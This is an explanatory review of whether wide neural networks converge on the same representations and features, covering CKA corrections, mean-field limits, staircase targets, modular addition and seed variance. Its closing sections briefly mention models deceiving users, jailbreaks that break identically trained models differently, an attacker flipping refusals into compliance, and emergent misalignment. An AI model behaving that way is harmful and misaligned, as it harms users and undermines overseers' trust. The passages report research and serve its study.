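Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that whether representations converge in general depends on how one measures similarity. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the feature kernels of two networks. When the networks are wide and the inputs few, CKA can be high even if the networks have nothing in common. In a layer with 8,000 neurons, for example, the activations for 1,000 unrelated inputs can all be nearly perpendicular to each other. Each input is then similar only to itself, so the kernels of any two such networks look alike. Wider networks get higher scores for this reason alone. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

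To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled pairs reach. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a second measure, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances.

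Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA and the neighbour count differ in more than whether they are global or local, because only CKA uses numerical similarities. They added a measure that is global but ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all inputs, directly or through other inputs, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with capability after the correction. The trend flattened when the links also had to match in length, and likewise when near neighbours had to match in distance. So the models agree about which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less about how strongly.

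DMFT predicts every entry of the feature kernel, so networks close to the same limit should agree on distances as well as neighbours. But a vision model and a language model have different limits because their architectures and data differ, so neither their disagreement about distances nor their shared neighbours is evidence for or against the theory.

The flaw in CKA more directly affects the earlier evidence from Vyas and colleagues, who used CKA to compare feature kernels across widths three years before this correction appeared. Some of the agreement they measured could come from width alone. Their comparison of single predictions does not have this problem.

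Comparing features in the strong sense is even harder. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks hidden activations into many components, few of which are active at once, and researchers treat these components as candidate features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained with different random seeds found partly different features. The features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the useful signal. The others responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, and in an artificial test case they were different ways of dividing up the same few directions. Before concluding that a width-512 and a width-4,096 network have different features, researchers must check that two autoencoders trained on the same network do not differ just as much.

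### A measure of difficulty that does not depend on width

For Bayesian learning, a proof can make the comparison with infinite width that no experiment can. The theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni, by which infinite and polynomial width make the same targets learnable, rests on a quantity they call reduced entropy:

s = −(1/n) · log P(loss ≤ ε), as n grows without bound

P is the probability that a random, untrained network of width n computes the target with an error of at most ε. The reduced entropy s is −ln P per neuron. If P falls from e^(−20,000) at n = 10,000 to e^(−40,000) at n = 20,000, s is 2 at both widths.

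With d inputs that are each 1 or −1, a large enough network can store the answer for all 2^d combinations, so s is finite for every target. The important question is whether s is much smaller than 2^d. When d = 35, there are about 34 billion combinations, while a polynomial such as d³ is only 42,875.

Vaintrob and Hänni prove that a target has polynomial reduced entropy exactly when a network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, can compute it. They show this by turning small networks into large ones and vice versa.

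### Cloning and subsampling

Suppose neurons A and B feed into two neurons in the next layer. The first receives twice A's activation minus B's, and the second receives A's activation plus three times B's. If A's activation is 3 and B's is 1, the first receives 5 and the second receives 6.

To double the width, we copy every neuron and halve every weight:

| | from A | from A′ | from B | from B′ |
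|---|---|---|---|---|
| to first neuron | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| to its copy | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| to second neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| to its copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Activations of 3, 3, 1 and 1 give results of 5, 5, 6 and 6. The wider network computes the same thing, and this works for any number of copies.

The improbability per neuron also stays the same. Each of these weights has a variance of 1/n under the prior, so the improbability of a set of weights is about n/2 times the sum of their squares. That sum is 15 in both the small matrix and the large one, so the improbability is 15 for two neurons and 30 for four, or 7.5 per neuron at either width.

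A random network never has exactly these weights, but other weights also work. The first neuron could have weights of 1.7 and 0.3 from A and A′ instead of 1 and 1, since A and A′ have the same activation and only the sum of the weights matters. The proof requires each neuron to get a few such sums approximately right and leaves everything else random. The number of sums depends on the small network, not the large one, so a small solution guarantees a low reduced entropy.

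In this example, we can easily shrink the network again by deleting one copy of each neuron and doubling the remaining weights. In an infinitely wide trained network, the neurons are draws from a distribution rather than exact copies, so the proof samples them at random. The main difficulty is that the data might have shaped the neurons slightly in a huge number of directions, which a small sample would lose. Vaintrob and Hänni avoid this problem by ranking the directions by their share of the feature kernel. The shares sum to at most 1, so at most 100 directions can have a share of 0.01 or more, whatever the width. The sample needs to preserve only these large directions, because the trained neurons are close to random in the others.

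The network's small size is also why few examples are enough. Networks with limited size and limited weights can compute only a limited range of functions, and with enough examples, none of these functions can fit the training data and still fail on new inputs.

### Neurons with jobs

We can picture each neuron in such a wide network as having a type. The weight between two neurons is random, with a distribution that depends only on their types.

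Suppose the target is "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄". Some neurons in the first hidden layer detect that x₁ and x₂ are both on, and others detect that x₃ and x₄ are both on. Neurons in the next layer take input from both groups and compute the "or". If the first hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, each group might contain 5,000 of them, and if it has a million, each might contain 500,000. Widening the network makes the groups larger but adds no new ones, since the number of groups depends on the task and the training data.

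This picture only roughly matches the theory, which works with feature kernels and allows neurons to vary continuously. But it shows how an infinite network can carry out a specific multi-step algorithm, and why a modest sample of its neurons can too.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is of little use for judging any particular network, because it guarantees only that some polynomial width is enough, and that width could be far more than 4,096. The degree of the polynomial grows with the number of layers, L. If the required width were d^(2L), for example, a network with d = 35 inputs would need 1.5 million neurons per layer at L = 2 and about 10³¹ at L = 10. Vaintrob and Hänni leave finite widths beyond the polynomial range to a companion paper.

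The theorem also assumes Bayesian learning, a bounded activation function and inputs that are equally likely strings of 1s and −1s. It therefore cannot explain why Vyas and colleagues' networks, which were trained on images and text, agreed.

Even where the theorem applies, networks that learn the same targets can compute them differently. If the target is the product of four inputs, each 1 or −1, one network could first compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and then multiply the results, while another could start with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Their outputs would be the same on every input, but their hidden features would differ. Infinite width does not necessarily determine the pairing, because the limit of a Bayesian network is in general a mixture of several self-consistent solutions, and each pairing could be one of them.

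## Can a solved limit say which features will be learned?

Matching a network's outputs does not determine its features, so the best evidence that a limit can identify features comes from problems simple enough to solve. In some of these, the solution shows which inputs the hidden neurons will learn to use or which waves they will respond to.

### Targets that form a staircase

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers that are 1 or −1 at random, and the right answer y depends on only three of them. Here are two such targets:

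y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁x₂x₃

The network has to learn which three coordinates matter. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied which targets of this kind a two-layer mean-field network can learn if it sees each example once and the number of examples is proportional to d. It can learn the first target but not the second. A fixed-kernel method needs on the order of d³ examples for either, because both contain a product of three coordinates. With d = 100, that is about a million examples, while the mean-field network needs some multiple of 100 for the first target.

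Following a single neuron shows where the difference comes from. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be its weights on the three relevant coordinates. Each starts at a size of about 1/√d, so all three start at zero when d is infinite. If we ignore the other inputs, the outgoing weight and the network's own output, training changes wᵢ at a rate equal to the average of

y · φ′(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) · xᵢ

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. While the weights are zero, the slope is the same for every input, so wᵢ moves only if y is correlated with xᵢ. In the first target, y·x₁ averages to 1 because of the term x₁, while y·x₂ and y·x₃ average to 0. Only w₁ grows.

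Once w₁ is no longer zero, the slope contains a part proportional to w₁x₁. Because y includes the term x₁x₂, the average of y·x₁·x₂ is 1, so w₂ begins to grow at a rate proportional to w₁. The slope then also contains a part proportional to w₁w₂x₁x₂, and the term x₁x₂x₃ in y makes w₃ grow. w₁ grows in proportion to the training time t, w₂ to t² and w₃ to t⁴. Ignoring constant factors, the three weights are about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 at t = 0.1.

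If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, each of w₁, w₂ and w₃ can move only if the other two are already nonzero. All three start at zero and stay there, so the limiting network never learns these coordinates.

The general condition is the merged-staircase property. A target has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one coordinate not in the earlier terms. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because x₁x₂x₃ adds both x₂ and x₃. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary, and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, so every neuron ends up with w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, and the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃.

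The limit makes this analysis possible because, as d grows, the equation for the distribution of neurons simplifies until a few numbers describe each neuron: its outgoing weight, its weights on the relevant coordinates and the norm of its remaining weights. The team compared this simplified equation with a real network of 100 neurons and d = 100, trained on a staircase with four steps. The equation tracked the test error until training converged. The network learned the products in order of increasing length, so in this experiment the limit correctly predicted which coordinates the network would use and in what order.

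### When "never" means "later"

A real network can learn x₁x₂x₃ eventually. With d = 100, its weights start at about 0.1 instead of zero, so w₂w₃ is about 0.01 and w₁ gets a small but nonzero gradient. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate how long this takes. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new coordinates that any of its products adds when the products are taken in the most favourable order. They conjecture that training on one new example per step takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

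| Target | Leap | Training steps | Steps for d = 100 | Examples for a fixed kernel, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | d² | 10,000 | 100 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1 million | 100 million |

Simple terms in the target therefore make complicated ones easier to learn. A target consisting only of a product of eight coordinates would take about d⁷ steps to learn, or 10¹⁴ for d = 100. If the target also contains the product of the first four coordinates, the leap falls to 4 and learning takes about a million steps.

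The team proved a version of the conjecture for certain targets with normally distributed inputs, training the two layers one after the other and making some changes to the training steps. They also trained a network of 300 neurons with d = 100 on a sum of four products, the longest with 14 coordinates. The test error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another group of coordinates.

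The mean-field equation could not have given these results, because it becomes unreliable after much more than d steps, so Abbe and colleagues had to analyse finite networks directly. The limit correctly predicts what a network learns early on, but it also predicts that the network never learns x₁x₂x₃, when in fact this only takes longer. The limit therefore cannot reliably rule out a feature in a network that trains for a long time.

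The features learned also depend on the training procedure. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, studied very large steps, each on a fresh batch of examples. In a single step with a batch size proportional to d, the hidden layer learns at most one direction. With this direction, the network can outperform one with a frozen hidden layer on the target x₁ + x₁x₂, because the second term also involves x₁, but the direction doesn't help with the second term of x₁ + x₂x₃. Further steps add directions that the staircase connects to earlier ones, and the number of steps no longer grows with d. But with fresh batches of this size, no fixed number of steps reaches a direction that has no linear trend and no such connection.

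Reusing examples relaxes this restriction. Moniri and Hassani cite several results in which narrow networks that reuse their batches need only roughly d examples to learn some targets that have no linear trend. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^(leap/2) examples are enough with several passes over the data. For x₁x₂x₃ and d = 100, that would be 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

### Adding on a circle

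In the staircase problems, the features are coordinates that appear in the target's formula. Modular addition is more surprising because trained networks solve it with waves, which are not part of the task's definition. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, for example, p = 12, and five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this for p = 113. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/p for the number a, where the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their sum. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

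cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is right. With k = 1, a wrong answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so the right answer barely stands out. The transformer added up the scores for five frequencies, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would get a total of 5, and an answer off by one would get about −2.

Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it, which confirmed that the network relies on these waves. The researchers had trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized all of these but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes over the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. This delayed generalization is called grokking. The waves began growing well before the jump, which came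 when weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

### Deriving the waves

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives the waves for a simpler case, without inspecting a trained network. The network has one hidden layer, an activation function that squares its input, and mean-field-type scaling. It trains with squared loss on all p² pairs, with added noise and weight decay, until its weights follow the Bayesian posterior.

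The derivation begins with the symmetries of the task. Modulo p, if a increases by 1, so does the right answer, and if a and b both triple, the right answer triples too. When p is prime, these symmetries imply that the network's average error is always the target multiplied by a single number m, the share of the target that the network hasn't learned yet. So m alone describes the background to which all neurons respond.

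The next step is to write a neuron's weights as a sum of waves, with one wave per frequency for a and another for b. In the solutions that matter, the two waves of a given frequency are equally strong. Let A be the square of their strength. The improbability of the neuron then contains one term for each frequency, proportional to

A − U·A² + A³

if we choose convenient constants. The first part comes from weight decay. The second is the benefit of fitting the data. It exists only if the neuron has the same frequency in both inputs, and U is proportional to m² and grows as the noise gets weaker. The last part is an extra penalty that the researchers added, without which the expression would fall without limit.

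With U = 1, the expression is lowest at A = 0, where the neuron has no wave. With U = 2, it is zero at both A = 0 and A = 1, so the two states are equally good. With U = 2.5, its lowest value is about −0.76, at A = 1.43. The best value of A therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when U reaches 2, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. The full formula multiplies the expression by p, which makes the jump sharp when p is large.

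The neurons don't all switch at once, because those that switch reduce the error m, which lowers U again. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel compare this to condensing vapour, in which each new droplet lowers the pressure that made it form. In their equations for p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, this mixed state starts at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30 per cent in between.

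Before the transition, the network amounts to a fixed kernel that gives equal weight to (p − 1)² combinations of waves, only a few of which are relevant to addition. This kernel needs about p² examples, the whole table, so it can do little more than memorize. After the transition, the neurons have waves that suit the task. In this sense, the theory predicts a change from memorizing to generalizing.

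### How well the theory agrees with experiment

Vaintrob and Greenspan describe this work as a complete account of what each neuron does in modular addition, and say that experiments confirm it to extremely high precision. They also say the theory predicts the fraction of pairs at which generalization begins, and that the Fourier modes follow from it.

The paper supports a weaker claim. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel solved their equations for modular addition numerically and noted that the waves have the same form as in earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, but they did not train any networks on the task. The training set contains all p² pairs, so there is no training fraction to predict, and the transition comes from changing the noise. The penalty they chose also treats each frequency separately, so the equations do not limit a neuron to one frequency. They report similar results with a more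 natural penalty, using an approximation.

The paper's precise comparison uses a different target, z + c·(z³ − 3z), where z is the input's position along one direction and c is a constant. The team trained 200 networks on 3,000 examples with 150 input coordinates. The distribution of the neurons' weights along that direction matched the prediction on both sides of the transition, and the agreement improved as they scaled up the problem. A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part. The network needs far fewer because the linear part reveals the direction, just as x₁ does in the staircase.

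In another test with only 600 examples, the networks went through the transition as their width was reduced from 2,800 to 700 neurons, and the narrowest ones showed a late drop in test loss like that in grokking. These results are good evidence for the theory's account of the transition, but the researchers had planted the feature in the target.

### The same waves without noise or infinite width

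Squared loss makes the theory simple because it turns the condition for m into an equation with one unknown. The Bayesian assumption gives the probability of each neuron, but we cannot use it to predict how many training steps a network like Nanda and colleagues' will take to generalize. The waves don't depend on squared loss or the Bayesian assumption.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derived them for finite networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all examples, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. With very weak regularization, the network with the lowest loss is the one with the largest margin for a given total weight size.

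Each neuron in the network has three sets of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the answer. Its average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of the three sets' strengths at that frequency. Suppose the squares of all the strengths can add up to at most 1. If the neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, divided equally among the three sets, each strength is √(1/3) = 0.577 and the product is 0.192. If it divides its weight equally between two frequencies, each strength is √(1/6) = 0.408 and the two products add up to 0.136. A neuron contributes most to the margin when it uses a single frequency.

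Morwani and colleagues prove that this holds for every neuron in the network with the largest margin, and that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies occur, provided the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. For p = 71, that means 35 frequencies and a width of at least 280. Trained networks agreed almost exactly when they used the regularization the theorem assumes. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, a typical neuron had about 90 per cent of its strength in one frequency. The same method identifies the relevant inputs in sparse parity and predicts that a neuron gives all of them weights of equal size.

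The theorem doesn't prove that training finds this network, and it doesn't fit every architecture. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple networks with one hidden layer use about p/2 frequencies, as the theorem predicts, while transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings can also lead to a different circuit. A symmetry argument could not have picked out the transformer's five frequencies, because multiplying all numbers by a constant turns any frequency into any other, which makes them all equally good for the task.

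### Comparing candidates instead of solving equations

Exact solutions like these become too difficult in deeper networks. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, by Rubin and colleagues, therefore derives only how quantities grow with the size of the problem, which is often much easier. The paper illustrates this with the integral of a function g(x/P) over all x. The integral's exact value depends on the details of g, but doubling P doubles the integral for any g.

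Their method assigns one of three patterns to each layer:

- The layer stays as it was at initialization, apart from any changes it inherits from the layer below.
- All its neurons respond somewhat more strongly to one feature.
- A few neurons specialize in the feature while the others remain random.

Simple rules then give the effect on the next layer. For example, if a layer amplifies a feature by a factor of 10, the next layer amplifies the cube of that feature by a factor of about 1,000. We should expect the least improbable combination.

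The method also covers an attention layer, which is hard to treat with exact theories. The target was a sum of products, each multiplying one number from one position in a text by two numbers from another position. For a text of L positions with d numbers each, the untrained pattern requires about Ld³ examples, while a pattern in which H attention heads specialize requires about √(HLd³). With one head, L = 100 and d = 10, that is 100,000 examples versus about 316, apart from constants. In experiments, the number of examples needed grew with L as predicted.

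This is the most general of the three approaches, and the only one that makes predictions about part of a transformer. Researchers have to specify a candidate feature, such as the direction that appears in the target, because the method does not discover features itself. It then estimates whether the network will learn the candidate, in which layer, and what resources that would take.

### Did the limit or the data do the predicting?

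In all these cases the researchers knew the target exactly, the inputs were random or covered every possible combination, and the networks had at most a few layers. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, likewise illustrates mean-field feature learning with neurons that line up with the directions of a teacher, which the researcher chooses before training starts.

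For modular addition, the features can mostly be identified from the data, because the symmetries of the addition table make waves the natural components. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel point out that this part of their argument holds exactly at any width and any noise level. Morwani and colleagues also arrive at waves without an infinite limit. The mean-field theory adds the condition under which neurons learn the waves instead of staying random.

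The limit contributes more in the staircase problems, where kernel theory and mean-field theory give different answers for the same target and inputs. For a fixed kernel, only the length of the longest product matters, so x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is as hard to learn as x₁x₂x₃. The mean-field equation correctly predicts that the shorter products make the longer one learnable and in what order the coordinates appear, but it needs the formula for the target. The limit helps to determine which of the features available in the data a network learns, in what order and from how many examples.

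For photographs or text, nobody can write down such a formula, and there is no exact symmetry to use instead. Applying these results would require a theory of the data that identifies which simpler patterns lead up to a complicated one. Suppose the last word of a sentence depends on a combination of three earlier words. If one of these words makes the ending more likely by itself, and a second adds to that, the text contains a staircase. If no single word or pair of words helps predict the ending, there is a leap of 3. Telling these cases apart requires studying the text.

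Language models' representations of numbers are another example. They contain components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write numbers in decimal, so a theorist would have to include that convention in the equations to predict these components.

Two recent papers address parts of the problem. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that DMFT describes feature learning only implicitly, and aims to compute the features themselves. It also stresses that the features' usefulness depends on the data distribution. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) treats the neurons of a two-layer network as entries in a dictionary and studies when the limit determines which entries are in use. Each entry is a list of weights, so someone would still have to work out what it means.

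*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the theory to language. It looks for abrupt changes during training and cites the theory of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel as the strongest justification for calling them phase transitions. But that theory describes networks at the end of training, with a known target and a varying amount of noise. The paper applies it by analogy, tracking its own statistical measures over time instead of deriving from the equations which features of language should appear.

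## Do these limits bear on how a large model will behave?

People are often interested in a network's features because they worry about what the network will do. AI safety researchers want to know whether a model will refuse a dangerous request or deceive its users in situations nobody has tested. Researchers disagree about whether theories of very wide networks can help predict this.

### Physics, biology and psychology

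Simon and colleagues compare their theory of training to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their theory farthest from behaviour, with interpretability in between.

Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of training to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, because concepts with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs using the brightness of pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory of training could be entirely correct and still not predict what a particular model does.

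They still expect the theory to help with safety by giving interpretability firmer foundations. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that each feature is a direction in activation space, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when networks satisfy these assumptions and explain how features form.

### Idealized models for interpretability

Vaintrob and Greenspan see a closer connection. When researchers say they understand a mechanism inside a network, they mean that it behaves like a simpler model they already understand. The simpler model behind sparse autoencoders, for example, comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics for reconstructing signals by assuming that most of their components are zero. On this view, interpretability needs a large collection of idealized models, and mean-field theory can supply them, as Vaintrob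 and Greenspan think it does for modular addition.

Vaintrob and Greenspan therefore reject the question of whether real models are in the mean-field regime or the kernel regime. No real model is wide enough for the distinction to apply to it as a whole, but one of its mechanisms may resemble the mean-field limit and another the kernel limit. This makes the limits useful even if the Discretization Hypothesis fails for the network as a whole. However, someone has to study the trained network to find out which idealization fits which mechanism, so the theory no longer predicts the features in advance. Vaintrob and Greenspan also expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks and for shallow mechanisms in deep ones. If a behaviour such as deception requires many steps of computation, it may be among the cases the theory describes worst.

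*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tools based on a related idea, renormalization, which physicists use to describe a system at a chosen level of detail. Renormalization averages out the finer details and adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Similarly, a small sparse autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists, while a larger one finds separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The goal is to determine which level of detail is enough to predict a given behaviour, and how much the discarded details could change it.

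Greenspan and colleagues want to build a toy model that shows how fine features combine into coarse ones, probably a small network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. They also want to build a general tool that extracts features from real models at an adjustable level of detail. They hope to repeat the path from *Toy Models of Superposition* to sparse autoencoders, but with a bound on the influence of whatever the tool leaves out.

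Such a bound is harder to get than an accurate average. Suppose a tool keeps 50 features and discards 10,000, each of which can change a model's tendency to refuse by 0.0001. If the discarded effects have random signs, they add up to about 0.01. If they all push the same way, they add up to 1, which might turn a refusal into compliance. An attacker can search for inputs where this happens. Simon and colleagues say that theories like theirs emphasize accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. Results about infinite width therefore do not provide the guarantee that safety would need. Greenspan and colleagues would ideally like a strict bound but think a probabilistic one is more realistic.

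Greenspan and colleagues' agenda also depends less on infinite width than one might expect. They treat width as a setting that selects a broad regime, such as the kernel regime, and not as the scale along which to simplify a network. Researchers have not yet found the right scale. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed tool may need too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees for idealized cases may weaken in real ones. They also warn that features that look negligible at a coarse level can still decide the outcome. The agenda is still a plan, with no finished tool to judge it by.

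### Two reviews and an objection about data

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues in *Quick Paper Review* in April 2026. He argued that their theory is far less ambitious than interpretability because it offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone auditing one. He regarded µP as the theory's only notable application and pointed out that one can also derive it from simple toy models.

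A few days later, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of tensor programs as the achievement of one brilliant researcher. On rereading the literature, he found that tensor programs built on earlier work at Google Brain, which had calculated how signals travel through deep networks with random weights. He now credits the field with cumulative progress and predictions that have been confirmed in practice. But he still calls a theory of which features networks learn "far from established".

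A commenter who had read up on µP saw nothing in it that could lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that µP itself is not relevant, except that it may discourage people from using the kernel limit as their toy model. He had mentioned µP only as evidence against the claim that theory has no successes.

A commenter on the first review raised a more serious objection: data deserves the attention. Deep learning theory has become sophisticated but still explains little about the best language models, so the missing complexity is probably in the data. The commenter draws a comparison with materials, where almost anything can behave like a gas, but the point at which a piece of metal breaks depends on the details of that piece. Theories of training have mostly found properties that, like gas behavior, don't depend on such details. Nobody can yet show from loss functions alone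 that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine.

Chan replied that theory was already sophisticated in 2016, when researchers showed that networks can memorize random labels, so the need to consider the task's structure is not a new discovery. He also doubted that the mathematical machinery had been necessary, since toy models of superposition use much less of it and have been more productive. If theories of learning have not been useful, he saw no reason to expect more from a theory of data. A rock does not generalize from any dataset, so the learner matters as well as the data.

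Simon and colleagues want both theories and list a theory of natural data as an open problem. The staircase results support wanting both, because predicting them required the mean-field equation and the exact formula for the target.

### What the limit implies about behaviour

We can derive one prediction about behaviour from the µP limit without identifying any features. In the limit, the trained function does not depend on the initial weights, even for unusual inputs, so differences in behaviour between seeds should fade as networks get wider, provided the data and their order stay the same. If they do not fade at practical widths, we could not use even a perfect solution of the limit to predict how a particular model behaves.

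Differences between seeds may shrink very slowly as width grows, because training can amplify them. The bounds for two-layer networks allow for this. Two networks of width n with different seeds start out differing by about 1/√n. If that difference grows tenfold every 1,000 steps, making the networks 100 times as wide makes the initial difference ten times smaller, which delays the point where they diverge by only 1,000 steps.

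Networks can agree on ordinary test data and differ elsewhere. In an early example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test data, and any two of them gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of examples on average. The team then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Many of the networks had apparently learned to rely on the words that the two sentences shared.

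All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. The experiment therefore shows that sharing pretrained features is not enough to determine a behaviour, but it does not test whether wide networks converge during pretraining.

In a later comparison, the larger model varied more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-Base and the wider and deeper BERT-Large. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. After a correction for sampling noise from the finite test set, the figures were 0.21 and 2.08, a hundredfold difference in variance. The limit would suggest the opposite, although neither model used µP and fine-tuning of BERT-Large is known to be unstable.

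### Many seeds of one language model

Newer studies vary the seed of pretraining itself. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was very similar across seeds, apart from some outlier runs.

Individual skills were less uniform. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Some of the smallest models never learned this. With 160 million parameters or more, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Each time, the skill appeared abruptly, when attention heads learned to attend to the previous token and to copy.

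The team also tested whether these attention patterns cause the behaviour. They took the patterns of the 16 most important heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the same model from just before the jump, which recovered most of the gain. Here behaviour can be inferred from features, so a theory that predicted when the heads form would also predict when the model acquires the skill.

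*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), is the closest existing test of the limit's prediction because it varies width while keeping depth fixed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hundreds of seeds at each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share of successful networks rose gradually as width increased. Single-layer networks failed on the longer numbers at every width, although they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly.

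These results affect how one should measure convergence. If a share p of networks shows a behaviour and the rest do not, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 when no network succeeds, 0.25 when half do and 0.09 when 90 per cent do. The variance can therefore rise before it falls as networks widen, so the rule that it falls as 1/n does not describe such a behaviour. Zero variance among narrow networks may only mean that they are too small to succeed.

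Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. For each size of Qwen2.5 model, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to new random weights 80 times, and each time continued training on news text with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one of which scored almost zero because it did not answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This agrees with the limit's prediction, but it could also happen if larger models are simply better at the task.

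Overall scores can hide differences between random seeds that remain in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models with 3 billion parameters that trained briefly on an artificial language before pretraining. Across three seeds, this raised the average score on a set of tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points, but its effect on the grammar test BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain on BLiMP.

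Safety-related behaviour can vary with the random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work in which measures of bias changed with the pretraining seed and overall harmfulness changed with the seed of harmless fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Only 2 of 12 open models showed this consistently across seeds, and the consistent cases were concentrated among the largest models. If larger models do behave more consistently across seeds, that behaviour can still be harmful.

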